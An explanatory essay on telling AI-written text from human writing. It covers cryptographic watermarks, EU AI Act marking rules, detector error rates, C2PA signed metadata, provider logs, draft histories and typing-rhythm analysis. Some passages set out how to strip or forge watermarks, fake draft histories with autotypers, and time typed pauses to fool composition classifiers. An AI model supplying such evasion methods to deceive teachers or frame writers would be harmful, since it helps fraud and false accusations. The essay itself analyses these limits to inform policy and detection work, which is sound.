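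Some models leave more room for a watermark because their choice of next token varies more. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human ratings can reduce variety further. If developers restored that variety, AI text would be harder to identify by style, but a watermark would probably be easier to detect.

### A mark that outsiders can't notice

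Aaronson's scheme and the SynthID-Text tournament match the model's probabilities when averaged over all possible keys. But an operator uses one key for a long time, and a determined user can collect thousands of answers. According to *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), the green list and Aaronson's scheme both fail a strict test that allows the outsider unlimited questions.

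Christ and colleagues define an undetectable watermark for language models with a test. An outsider can send prompts to the original model and to a second system, which is either the same model or its watermarked version, and can choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if no program that runs in a realistic time can identify the second system with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The time limit is necessary because someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible key.

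A simple scheme can watermark text without making it read differently. A secret function gives every possible response a random-looking string of b bits. The program generates whole responses until one has a string of all zeros, then returns that response. The checker computes the string for a text and looks for all zeros. With b = 10, the program generates an average of 1,024 responses for each one it returns, and a human text has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being mistaken for a watermarked one.

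The strings have nothing to do with what the responses say, so choosing by them is the same as choosing at random, provided that the same response almost never comes up twice. For a question about the capital of France it comes up nearly every time. If the string for "Paris" is not all zeros, the program would have to go on generating until it found a different answer, and users would notice. So the scheme measures how many random bits went into a response, which is

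empirical entropy = −log₂ P(response, given the prompt)

A response with a one in a million chance of being generated has about 20 bits of information. If a response has fewer bits than a set threshold, the program returns it without a mark. Christ and colleagues prove that every undetectable watermark must leave such responses unmarked.

The simple scheme is slow, and changing one word destroys the mark. The main scheme works inside a single response. The program writes normally until its choices add up to enough bits of randomness, then uses that stretch of text and the key to produce the hidden randomness for the next stretch. The ordinary stretch contains so much free choice that it practically never occurs twice, so the hidden randomness practically never repeats either. This removes the flaw that repeated wording causes in Aaronson's scheme.

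For this scheme Christ and colleagues prove, for any language model:

- Nobody without the key can feasibly tell the watermarked model from the original, so the mark can't make the answers noticeably worse on any task.
- A text that somebody wrote independently of the key has a negligible chance of testing positive.
- The key-holder can detect any response with enough empirical entropy. The amount required grows with the square root of the length, so a response four times as long needs only twice as much.

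With a small change, the scheme also detects an unbroken excerpt from a response.

These results assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions a computer can easily calculate but can't feasibly reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The results also assume that the key stays secret and that the operator's program has access to the probabilities at every step, which it does. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* builds an undetectable scheme on a different assumption, that a certain kind of equation system is hard to solve when some of the given answers are wrong.

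"Undetectable" here means that people without the key can't tell the watermarked text from the same model's unmarked text. Claude's prose with a perfect watermark would still sound like Claude, and Pangram could still flag it as AI-written.

### A mark that carries an account number

With the watermark described so far, the key-holder learns only that a particular model probably produced at least part of the text. Cryptographers call this a zero-bit watermark. The simplest way to learn more is to change the key now and then, because the matching key then also shows roughly when the text was written. Aaronson has suggested that a mark could include which model wrote the text, and perhaps a few more bits such as a timestamp.

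A watermark could also identify the account that produced the text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives romance scams as a reason to want this. A messaging platform that detects a chatbot writing to a victim can ban the account, but the scammer then moves to another platform. If the text revealed the scammer's account with the AI company, the company could cut off access and the police would have a name to investigate.

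Giving every user a separate key would be impractical. Cohen and colleagues mention 180 million monthly users of ChatGPT, and a checker would have to try every key on every text. At a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 per key, a human text would also match about 5,400 accounts.

One solution is to write the account number in binary. Numbering 180 million accounts takes 28 binary digits. The operator makes two keys for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1, which comes to 56 keys. To mark a response for an account, the program uses the 28 keys that match the digits of that account's number. The checker tests the text against both keys for each digit to see which one was used.

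Reading the digits takes more text than detecting the watermark, since each digit needs its own evidence. Suppose each token counts toward one digit and is green 65% of the time under the right key and 50% of the time under the wrong one. Reading one digit with an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 200 tokens, so all 28 take about 5,600 tokens, or 4,200 words. Better codes could shorten this a lot, but not below about 420 tokens. Cohen and colleagues designed their scheme so that a short text is still detectable, but identifying a person takes a longer one.

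Mistakes are also worse than in ordinary detection. With 28 digits and those error rates, the checker misreads at least one digit in about 3% of texts. Two thirds of the possible 28-digit numbers belong to real accounts, so a misread number would usually point to an innocent customer. An operator would want extra digits to detect errors, and those digits require still more text.

Users can also mix their outputs, as when three people write a legal brief together, each with their own account. To trace such text, Cohen and colleagues borrow codes that film distributors can use to trace leaked copies. If no more than a set number of people collude, and they use enough text from the model, the code identifies at least one of them, with only a negligible chance of identifying anyone else.

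Watermarks can raise a privacy problem because users may have no way of finding out that a text identifies them. *Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extends the undetectable watermark so that a response can hide any message, and proves that nobody without the key can distinguish such responses from ordinary ones. A company using this method could put an account number in every answer, and no test by its customers would reveal it. Anthropic states that Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat. With an undetectable scheme, customers would have to trust such a statement or rely on an auditor with access to the company's systems. One reader of Aaronson's blog predicted that companies will eventually add user IDs if the watermark has room for them, whatever they promise now.

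Companies that store conversations can already search them for a text. Aaronson considered such a database as an alternative to watermarking, but saw two problems. Answering outsiders' questions about whether it contains a text could reveal what other people have been doing with the chatbot. It would also be hard to distinguish text that only this model would have produced from text that anyone would have produced, such as a list of the first hundred primes. A plain watermark doesn't require the company to keep conversations. A watermark with an account number brings back much of the privacy problem, because it would go wherever anyone pasted the text and would still lead to the user after the company had deleted its records.

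A watermark that carried an account number would matter most to people who use a chatbot to hide their identity, such as a peer reviewer who has one rewrite a review to disguise its style. The rejected author would find the rewritten review harder to trace, but the AI company, or anyone who could force the company to use its key, could easily trace it to the reviewer's account.

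## What can a text watermark not show?

Until 2026, AI companies decided for themselves whether to watermark text. Google began watermarking Gemini's answers in 2024, while OpenAI built a text watermark but chose not to release it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as AI-generated. Few people can check text for these marks yet, and a check shows less than they might expect.

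### What the law requires

The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", according to the wording quoted in Verfassungsblog (2026). Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives the details. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by August, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

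According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, signatories have agreed to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. They must also provide a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers get free access without volume limits. By 2 February 2027, the companies' detectors must work together so that someone with a text of unknown origin doesn't have to try each one in turn.

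Under a separate rule, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out the odd result that a newspaper can print a fully AI-written article without a label, while a text that Claude only proofread may carry a hidden mark, although the Act exempts proofreading. The point about proofreading is weaker than it sounds, because a model that corrects only grammar usually chooses too few words for a checker to detect the mark.

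### Who marks text, and who can check it

The three largest providers have interpreted the same obligation quite differently:

| Company | Text it marks | Who can check text for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of all the Claude models it lists, worldwide | Eligible organisations and some business customers |
| Google | Gemini's consumer products | No public text checker; its public portal takes photos, video and audio |
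| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and output of customers who switch the mark on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic marks text everywhere because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models going back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings. Regulators, news media and educational institutions are among the organisations that can apply to use the detector, but a student accused on the basis of a Claude mark cannot run the test themselves.

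OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives.

Two days later, Google opened its SynthID portal to everyone. The portal also recognises marks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). The public therefore has a shared checker for pictures and sound, but nothing comparable for text. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), Aaronson said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had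 no effective detection tools.

### What a detected mark proves

Anthropic says that finding the mark means Claude was probably involved with the text at some point. The test cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. It also cannot show what happened to the text afterwards, such as whether somebody shortened it or combined it with other material.

A text watermark can show that a machine helped produce a text, but not who did the thinking behind it. If Claude translates a novelist's story from Shona into English, the translation carries a strong mark, although the novelist created the plot, characters and scenes. If a student has Claude devise an argument but writes every sentence herself, her essay carries no mark. CEPA, a policy institute, makes the same point about reports, manuscripts and cover letters.

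A watermark detector can also flag human text by mistake. The advertised false positive rate is an average over all the keys the operator might have drawn, but an operator keeps using the same key. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheme in which nine keys out of ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it. The average is 1%, but an operator who drew the tenth key would wrongly flag ten times as much human text as advertised.

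Dao and colleagues simulated many keys for real schemes to see how much the false positive rate varies between them. For textGrain, which they rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report, the average rate stayed near the 1% target, but some keys had rates well above it. The operator of the SynthID detector that Google probably uses sets its threshold by scoring a sample of unmarked text, which works only if the sample resembles the text checked later. On Python code, every key missed the target.

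These were not the companies' own keys. Google or Anthropic may have tested its key on many kinds of text and corrected the threshold, but outsiders cannot tell.

If a watermarking scheme's false positive rate is correct on average over all keys, an operator can limit the share of keys with high rates by setting a lower target. When the average is at most t, at most a share t/a of the keys can have a rate above a. An operator who wants 99.5% of keys to stay at or below 0.5% can set t at 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000. By the usual bell-curve calculation, a text would then have to be about three times as long to reach the threshold as it would with a 1% target. This method does not work for detectors that rely on a sample of unmarked text.

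Checking a text for several companies' watermarks raises the chance of a false positive. An editor who ran ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would get at least one false positive on nearly 10% of human-written texts. Once the detectors work together, as the Code requires from February, somebody will have to set a combined threshold.

### Short passages and rewritten ones

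In OpenAI's tests of a deployed watermark, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there is less freedom to choose words. So at the Code's minimum length, the detector may miss one marked passage in five even on a favourable subject.

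*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested Google's published SynthID-Text method on two models with downloadable weights. Detection was near chance on code, and the watermark lowered the code's correctness by three points on one model and by too little to measure on the other. On prose, the watermark's effect was no larger than that of generating the answer again with different random numbers. This is good evidence about the method, but not about the settings that Anthropic and Google use, which remain secret.

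Editing weakens the mark further. After a quarter of the words had changed, OpenAI's detector found its mark in only 17% of passages. Such a steep fall is less surprising given how these marks work. The checker has to recalculate each word's secret number from the tokens just before it, one in the green-list scheme and four in SynthID-Text, so every replaced token also spoils the positions after it. If an editor replaces tokens at random places, the share of usable positions falls quickly:

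| Tokens replaced | Usable positions, one previous token | Text needed for the same confidence | Usable positions, four previous tokens | Text needed for the same confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.5 times as much | 59% | 2.9 times |
| 25% | 56% | 3.2 times | 24% | 18 times |
| 50% | 25% | 16 times | 3% | about 1,000 times |

The table is a simplification because people rarely edit at random. Someone who rewrites one paragraph in four leaves the watermark nearly intact in the other three. The table still fits Anthropic's description that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a full rewrite will.

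Anthropic adds that after a full rewrite it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is fair if a person did the rewriting. If another company's model did it, the text is still AI-generated, and the argument may still be Claude's. A detector based on style may then work better than the watermark. Pangram, for example, detected most of the machine text that Jabarian and Imas had put through a commercial rewriting tool.

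### Can any mark survive a determined rewriter?

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks, which nobody can remove without making the text noticeably worse, are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered text is still a good answer to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that fairly often preserve the quality, and that a long enough series of these changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or any knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

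A watermark detector can flag only a few of all the good answers to a prompt, because otherwise it would wrongly flag many that people wrote themselves. Enough random changes turn a marked answer into something close to a random pick from all those good answers, with little dependence on the original wording. The detector will then flag it about as rarely as it flags unmarked text.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* tested the assumptions behind automated attacks on watermarks and found that they mostly didn't hold in practice. Every text still had traces of the original after hundreds of edits. The programs that judged the texts' quality were right 77% of the time, so mistakes accumulated. The attacks removed the watermark in only 26% of attempts.

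That is reassuring only about one slow method of removal, and the judges are likely to improve as language models do. Most people wouldn't need an attack as laborious as the one in the theorem, which assumes somebody who can't produce equally good text without the marked model. Anyone with a capable unmarked model can have it reword the answer or write one from scratch.

Cryptographers have designed watermarks that provably survive a limited amount of change to the text. The first undetectable watermark, by Christ and colleagues, can be detected only if a long stretch of text is left untouched. Later ones use a pseudorandom code, a signal that looks random to anyone without the key but that the key-holder can recover even after many of its symbols have changed. Most of these require text in which the model had a lot of free choice. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, by Mazor, Morgan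 and Pass, describes one that needs only one bit of choice in a fixed share of the tokens and survives the random replacement of nearly half of all tokens, assuming that a well-studied problem about noisy equations is hard to solve.

Mazor and colleagues also explain why a mark in such text can't survive more than this. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, each either "zero" or "one". Someone who may change up to ten tokens can turn it into any of 616,666 of the 1,048,576 possible texts, or about 59%. If the mark survived every such change, the detector would also flag about 59% or more of texts produced by coin tosses.

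None of this contradicts Zhang and colleagues, who set no limit on how much the attacker may change. The strongest guarantee from Mazor and colleagues also assumes that tokens are replaced at random places, but a person who wants to remove a mark chooses where to edit. When the attacker chooses the edits, their guarantee covers only changes to a small share of tokens, and that share shrinks roughly sixteenfold each time the proportion of tokens the model can choose freely halves. Robust marks therefore help most against editors who aren't trying to remove them.

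### Models that leave no mark

People can often get unmarked AI text without editing it. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's answers have no watermark by default. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* predicts that some companies outside the EU's jurisdiction will keep offering unmarked text, and also mentions models that people run on their own hardware.

Models with downloadable weights are the hardest case. Most watermarks are in the program that draws the tokens, and whoever runs the model controls that program. Developers can add Google's open-source SynthID Text to these models, but users can leave it out. To get around this, *OpenStamp* (2026) describes building the mark into the weights of the model's last layer. The mark withstood paraphrasing and further training better than earlier methods. Detection with statistical guarantees is still future work, so nobody can yet say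 how often the detector would flag a human text. Developers can also choose not to use the method.

How much a missing mark proves depends on how much machine text carries marks that the checker can read. The figures below are invented, and they assume a false positive rate of 1%:

| Machine text with a mark the checker can read | Share of those marks the detector finds | A missing mark favours a human author by |
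|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 90% | 95% | 6.8 to 1 |
| 100% | 95% | 20 to 1 |

The situation of an instructor with access to one company's detector is probably near the top of the table, where a missing mark should hardly change anyone's view of who wrote the text. The bottom row would apply only if every model marked its output and nobody rewrote the text.

### Forged marks and secret detectors

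A watermark can also appear in text that the model didn't write, for example if someone forges it. One assessment for the European Commission (2026) counts how hard a watermark is to learn and forge as part of its reliability. An outsider with enough of a model's output can start to learn the pattern of a green-list watermark, but not that of an undetectable one.

Some forgeries don't require knowing a watermark's pattern. If a watermark survives light editing, it also survives a light edit that reverses the meaning. Somebody could add the word "not" to a watermarked medical answer and present the result as the chatbot's advice. They could also have a chatbot reword someone's writing, then pass off the watermarked version as the original.

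To frame a writer this way, the forger has to get the marked version to the person who judges it. That would be difficult with an essay that a student uploaded directly to the university, and easier with a manuscript that reached an editor through other people. The writer's best defence is an earlier copy with different wording and no mark, because the accuser then has to explain where the marked version came from.

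Companies restrict access to their detectors partly to prevent forgery. Anyone who could run unlimited tests could keep altering a watermarked text until the watermark disappeared, or a human text until one appeared. Restricting access makes both harder, but it also means everyone else has to trust the company about how often the detector is wrong.

Nemecek and colleagues consider this the central problem with the current arrangement. Within a week of Anthropic announcing its watermark, a free tool that claimed to remove it received more than 10,000 endorsements on the programming site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Neither Anthropic nor its critics could prove whether the watermark identified users, because no outside test would show whether each customer had a separate key.

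Some of the proposed remedies wouldn't help forgers much. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release pairs of answers with and without the mark, disclose their settings, and let accredited auditors inspect how they manage keys. They also want a detector that returns a confidence score, so researchers can measure how editing affects the deployed mark. An attacker could use that score to see whether each small change was working, which a yes-or-no answer often wouldn't reveal. Giving scores only to vetted researchers, with a limit on the number of tests, seems a reasonable compromise.

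### Do marks help more than they mislead?

Text watermarks are probably most useful against people who don't try to hide their use of AI. CEPA cites University of Reading researchers who submitted fully AI-written answers to real exams, and 94% of the answers went undetected. By OpenAI's figures, its watermark would identify about 95% of unedited 300-word answers on a subject like psychology. But ChatGPT's text carries no watermark by default in Britain, where Reading is, so the check would work there only if students used a watermarked model such as Claude.

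For ordinary English prose, a good style detector such as Pangram already identifies AI writing better than a watermark does, and it doesn't need any AI company's cooperation. The stronger argument for watermarks is that they could keep working if post-training stopped giving models a recognisable style.

Watermarks may make unmarked text look trustworthy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The False Positives of AI Watermarking* (2023) illustrates this with a proposed law requiring a bright red border on every AI-generated image. Since the technology was largely open source, many fakes would lack the border, and people might trust those fakes more than before. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an August opinion piece in *Time*, similarly warns of false confidence in content marked as genuine.

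For text, this danger is probably small for now because hardly anyone can run the check. It will grow if detectors become public, especially where people gain most from deception. A student in a hurry may paste in whatever the chatbot produced, but someone running a fraud or a propaganda campaign has good reason to use an unmarked model. Finding no mark in a suspicious text is therefore least informative in these high-stakes cases.

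A detected watermark can also mislead. The Monash article raises the concern that people will treat it as a sign of wrongdoing even when the writer had a good reason to use AI. Employers and publishers without a rule on AI use may be tempted to treat the watermark as a substitute for one.

Detectors could make both negative and positive results harder to misread by wording them more precisely. "No AI detected" can give readers false confidence that a person wrote the text. "No Claude watermark found; this test cannot detect other models or rewritten text" is clumsier but accurate. For a positive result, a detector could say that Claude probably produced some of the wording, but may have only translated or heavily edited someone else's text.

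## Can a record of the writing process show who wrote a text?

Las Vergnas imagined two researchers who reach identical text by different routes. No test on the wording can tell them apart, but a recording of each at work would quickly do so. The limit on detectors still applies, but now to the text and the recording together, and the two recordings would be very different.

AI writing can resemble human writing, which is the reason to keep evidence while the writer works instead of inferring a text's origin afterwards. But people can lose or fake a record.

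### What a digital signature proves

Many records carry a digital signature, which lets a reader check who vouched for something and whether anyone has changed it since. It works in four steps:

1. The signer creates two linked keys: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have.
2. A program turns the text into a number called a hash. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash.
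3. The program combines the hash with the private key to calculate another number, the signature, which goes with the text.
4. The reader's program recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature fits it.

In a toy version of RSA, one of the older methods, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the text's hash is 4. To sign, the program raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the reader raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash. If someone had altered the text so that its hash was 5, the check would still give 4 and the signature would fail. With numbers this small, anyone could factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody is known to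 have factored.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. It does not show who or what wrote it, since a person can sign a chatbot's essay as easily as their own. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the same distinction for signed metadata, where a signature shows which key signed the statements and that nobody has altered them, but not that they are true.

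A signature therefore shows who takes responsibility for a text better than it shows who wrote it. If Stanley Druckenmiller had signed his *Wall Street Journal* column, readers would have known that he stood behind it, which he never disputed, but not who chose the words. Knowing who stands behind a text is usually enough for a contract or a payment instruction, because the other party needs to know who is bound by it, not who drafted it.

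### Signed metadata for text

The main standard for signed provenance records comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that a program collects statements about a file's origin and signs them on behalf of the signer, producing a package called a manifest. Camera makers and image generators already attach manifests to pictures, but screenshots and most upload services remove them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats a manifest as evidence when it is present but draws no conclusion when it is absent.

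Text is harder to label because a plain message can only hold a manifest among its words. A PDF can carry one, but copying a paragraph out of the PDF doesn't copy the manifest. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the European Code exempts free-form text from its metadata rule for this reason.

Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard, from April 2026, includes a method for plain text. It converts each byte of the manifest into one of 256 invisible Unicode characters, which normally select a variant form of the character before them. These characters stay with the text when somebody copies and pastes it. According to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a program that implements the method, the standard recommends it only where nothing else is feasible. The manifest can also be removed easily. In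 the documentation's example, one command removes it from the sentence "Hello world." and leaves the visible text unchanged.

In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks the standard's rules for these hidden characters. They accept that the characters are unlikely to disrupt searching or display. The committee had already taken the view that such information belongs in formats like HTML and PDF, which sit on top of plain text.

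By default, the company whose software or hardware creates a manifest also signs it. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension, lets a named person add proof of their identity and role. Without that proof, a manifest on an essay would show what the word processor recorded but not who was using it.

The system also has security problems. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that an attacker can replace a manifest's timestamp without detection, and that approved checking programs don't have to check whether a key has been revoked. Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checker still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid. An image from an Arizona state pilot project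 passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

These tests used images, but text manifests depend on the same signatures and timestamps. The timestamp may matter more for text, because a writer accused of copying a chatbot often needs to show that the words existed before a certain date. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying yet on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence and report that version 2.4 fixed none of the problems they had raised.

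### A search of the provider's own answers

An AI company can also search its stored answers for a disputed text, which Aaronson considered as an alternative to watermarking. A match would be unusually good evidence, because it would identify the conversation, including its date, account and prompt. The EU's Code leaves logging optional, although its first draft required it "where necessary", according to Freshfields.

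One simple way to search is to split each text into overlapping runs of eight words and count how many runs it shares with each stored answer. A 300-word answer has 293 such runs. If someone replaces words at random places, each change breaks up to eight runs:

| Words replaced | Runs still matching, out of 293 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 126 |
| 25% | 29 |
| 50% | 1 |

Any one run of words might turn up by coincidence among billions of answers, but 29 runs from the same answer almost certainly would not. So a log could still identify a text after a quarter of its words had changed, though not after a full rewrite. OpenAI's watermark detector, which also fails after a full rewrite, found the watermark in only 17% of passages with a quarter of their words changed.

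Keeping the answers is a bigger problem for privacy than for storage. A billion answers of 300 words take up about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk, although a searchable index with backups needs many times as much. The privacy problem is that the company has to keep its customers' conversations. It could keep only the hashes of the runs and delete the readable text, but then it would lose the prompt, and it could still confirm to a court or an employer that its chatbot had produced a particular letter.

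A match between a text and a company's log of chatbot output can mislead without the prompt. If a student writes an essay and has a chatbot correct the commas, the log contains nearly the whole essay as the chatbot's output. Somebody could also put another person's article in the log by pasting it in and asking the chatbot to repeat it. In both cases the full conversation would show that the chatbot didn't write the text, but only if the company had kept it and agreed to open it. A log also covers only one company's models, so a text with no match could still have come from another company's model.

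### Draft histories

Most process records in use today come from the writer's own software. Google Docs keeps a version history, and several products replay it or report how much of a text the writer typed or pasted. According to EdSurge's *Should Instructors Ask Students to Show Document Histories* (2024), Grammarly's customers generated more than 2 million such reports within about two months of the launch of its Authorship tool.

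In *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, Gortmaker (2026) describes using a free program called Process Feedback for two years, in small seminars and a 70-student lecture course. The program analyses how a Google document was drafted and revised, and he uses the results to talk with students about how they write and to enforce his rules on AI. He still runs Pangram for a first check, but learns little from its reports about how a student worked.

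A draft history shows when words appeared in a document. In *Reviewing students' version histories for AI*, a professor's account of grading in 2025, the students who did best spent about four hours on an assignment over a few days, starting from an outline and notes. Copying a finished text leaves a different history, because a student typing at 52 words a minute, the average in one large typing study, can copy a 1,500-word essay in about half an hour. But a student who typed up their own handwritten draft would leave much the same history as one who copied someone else's text.

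A student can also write their own sentences from a plan made by a chatbot. Some of the professor's students had a chatbot produce a detailed outline, which his rules allowed, and then filled it in themselves. Their histories would show real drafting. Only one student linked to the chatbot conversation, so the professor had to rely on what the others told him.

Recording chatbot use along with the document closes part of this gap. *NIRVANA* (2026) replays student essays together with the students' use of ChatGPT. One student copied most of the assignment into ChatGPT and received a complete essay, while another used it mainly for grammar, spelling and vocabulary. The replays show who led the writing far better than the finished essays could. But they cover only the recorded workspace, so they would miss a student's use of a chatbot on a phone.

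### Typing and composing

A program can type a chatbot's essay into a document as slowly as the user likes. Students already use these "autotypers", according to Constantin's *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (2026). The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) reports that companies large and small use social media to promote tools for fooling teachers and detectors.

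Some process trackers therefore look at the typing itself. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that uses typing rhythm and editing patterns to judge whether a person or a program is typing. In a test, it could distinguish volunteers from an OpenAI agent operating the workspace. The test covered only one agent on one task with a 20-minute limit, so it is weak evidence about programs designed to pass as human. The platform also would not catch a person who copies a chatbot's answer by hand, because a person is doing the typing.

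Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, tries to distinguish composing from copying. People who compose tend to pause before the harder parts of a sentence because they are still working out what to write. When people copy, their speed depends mostly on the physical act of typing. Condrey measures the correlation between the complexity of each piece of text and the length of the pause before it. The correlation is typically 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The two ranges come mostly from different people doing different tasks, which could explain some of the gap.

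Condrey also trained a classifier on the typing records of 4,971 essay writers and tested it against four kinds of fake, from simple pasting to expert forgery. Its AUROC was 0.83. If the scores for real and fake records follow bell curves of similar width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest writers would catch about 16% of the fakes. Setting the threshold so that the two error rates are equal would misclassify about a quarter of each group. Condrey's company sells tools of this kind, so these figures probably don't understate how well the classifier works.

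In earlier work, Condrey forged typing rhythms well enough to evade at least 99.8% of checks by five classifiers. He argues that the rhythm of composing is harder to forge because the pauses have to match the meaning of the text. These pauses may be easier to fake than he expects, because one measure of complexity he suggests is how surprising a word is after the words just before it, which a program can calculate and use to time its pauses. Convincing false starts and revisions would take more work, though a language model could probably write those too.

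The method also works poorly for some people. Writers using a second language may pause to find words even when they are copying, so their copying can look like composing. Someone who dictates leaves no typing record for the first draft, and a tremor or a screen reader changes the timing for reasons unrelated to thought. Typing rhythm can also identify the person typing. Condrey rounds every interval to 5 milliseconds to make identification harder, but hasn't yet tested on real rounded data how much this protects privacy.

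### Certificates of human authorship

Publishers and prizes can instead ask writers to declare that they worked without AI, as the Caine Prize will from 2027. A certificate based on such a declaration depends on the writer's honesty. If 99% of people who wrote unaided would sign, and 90% of people who had used a model would too, a signature would be only 1.1 times as likely from someone who wrote unaided as from someone who had used a model.

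The declaration is more useful after a dispute begins. A publisher that can show the writer lied doesn't have to argue about whether its rules banned AI, because the writer agreed to them in writing. This discourages people from signing falsely, but only if there is some chance they will be caught.

Humanly backs its certificate with more evidence. The platform records the writing session, including pasted text and requests to its built-in chatbot, and signs the result with its own key so the writer can't edit it afterwards. Readers can replay how the text was written. Zhu and colleagues suggest using it for coursework, peer review and social media posts whose writers want to answer accusations of using AI. A conference could give referees an approved chatbot and check how they had used it if somebody complained about a review.

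The signature protects the record from later changes, but it can't prove that the person typing composed the text. Somebody who copies a chatbot's essay from another screen by typing it slowly, with a few corrections, could receive a valid certificate for it.

### The cost to honest writers

Once records exist, people may expect every honest writer to have one. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025), a *New York Times* story, describes Leigh Burrell, a student in Houston who received a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her final grade because her professor believed AI had written it. Students afraid of the same accusation were recording their screens for hours while they did homework. Texas A&M University Writing Center's *Protecting Against Accusations of Inappropriate AI Use* advises students to keep their notes and successive versions.

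Some teachers have moved the burden of proof to the student. In Faculty Focus' *Tracking the Draft*, an instructor explains a rule that if a detector flags a paper, the student may be considered to have cheated unless they can prove they wrote it. The instructor meant the rule as protection and showed the class how to use version histories. But a missing history is weak evidence of cheating if many honest students don't have one.

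Suppose an instructor asks 100 students for the draft history of their essays. Ten had a chatbot write the essay, and six of them have no history to show. Of the 90 honest students, 18 have none either, because they wrote on paper, worked offline or pasted the final draft into a new file. So 18 of the 24 students without a history, or three quarters, did nothing wrong. That share would fall if the instructor asked only students whose essays a good detector had flagged, but most of the evidence would then come from the detector.

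Recording also changes how writing feels. Zhu and colleagues had three groups of 30 people try their platform, one as task setters, one as writers and one as readers of the certificate. On a five-point scale, readers rated the fairness and trustworthiness of the evidence 4.36 on average. Writers' answers to questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety averaged 3.73, and some writers were uneasy about such detailed recording.

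Las Vergnas recommends that writers document their work selectively and opposes making this compulsory surveillance. He has published the main chatbot conversation behind his own article. A researcher writing about AI can do that with little harm, but a novelist's abandoned chapters and a lawyer's notes on a client are confidential. Writers with such material need a record they can keep private and show to one trusted person if a dispute arises.

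### Questioning the writer

An instructor who doubts that a student wrote an essay can also talk to the student. Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with hidden respondents and tries to work out which is a machine. A detector has only the finished essay, so it can't follow up on anything strange, as the interrogator can. Schnell quotes Socrates' complaint, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that written words give the same answer however often one questions them.

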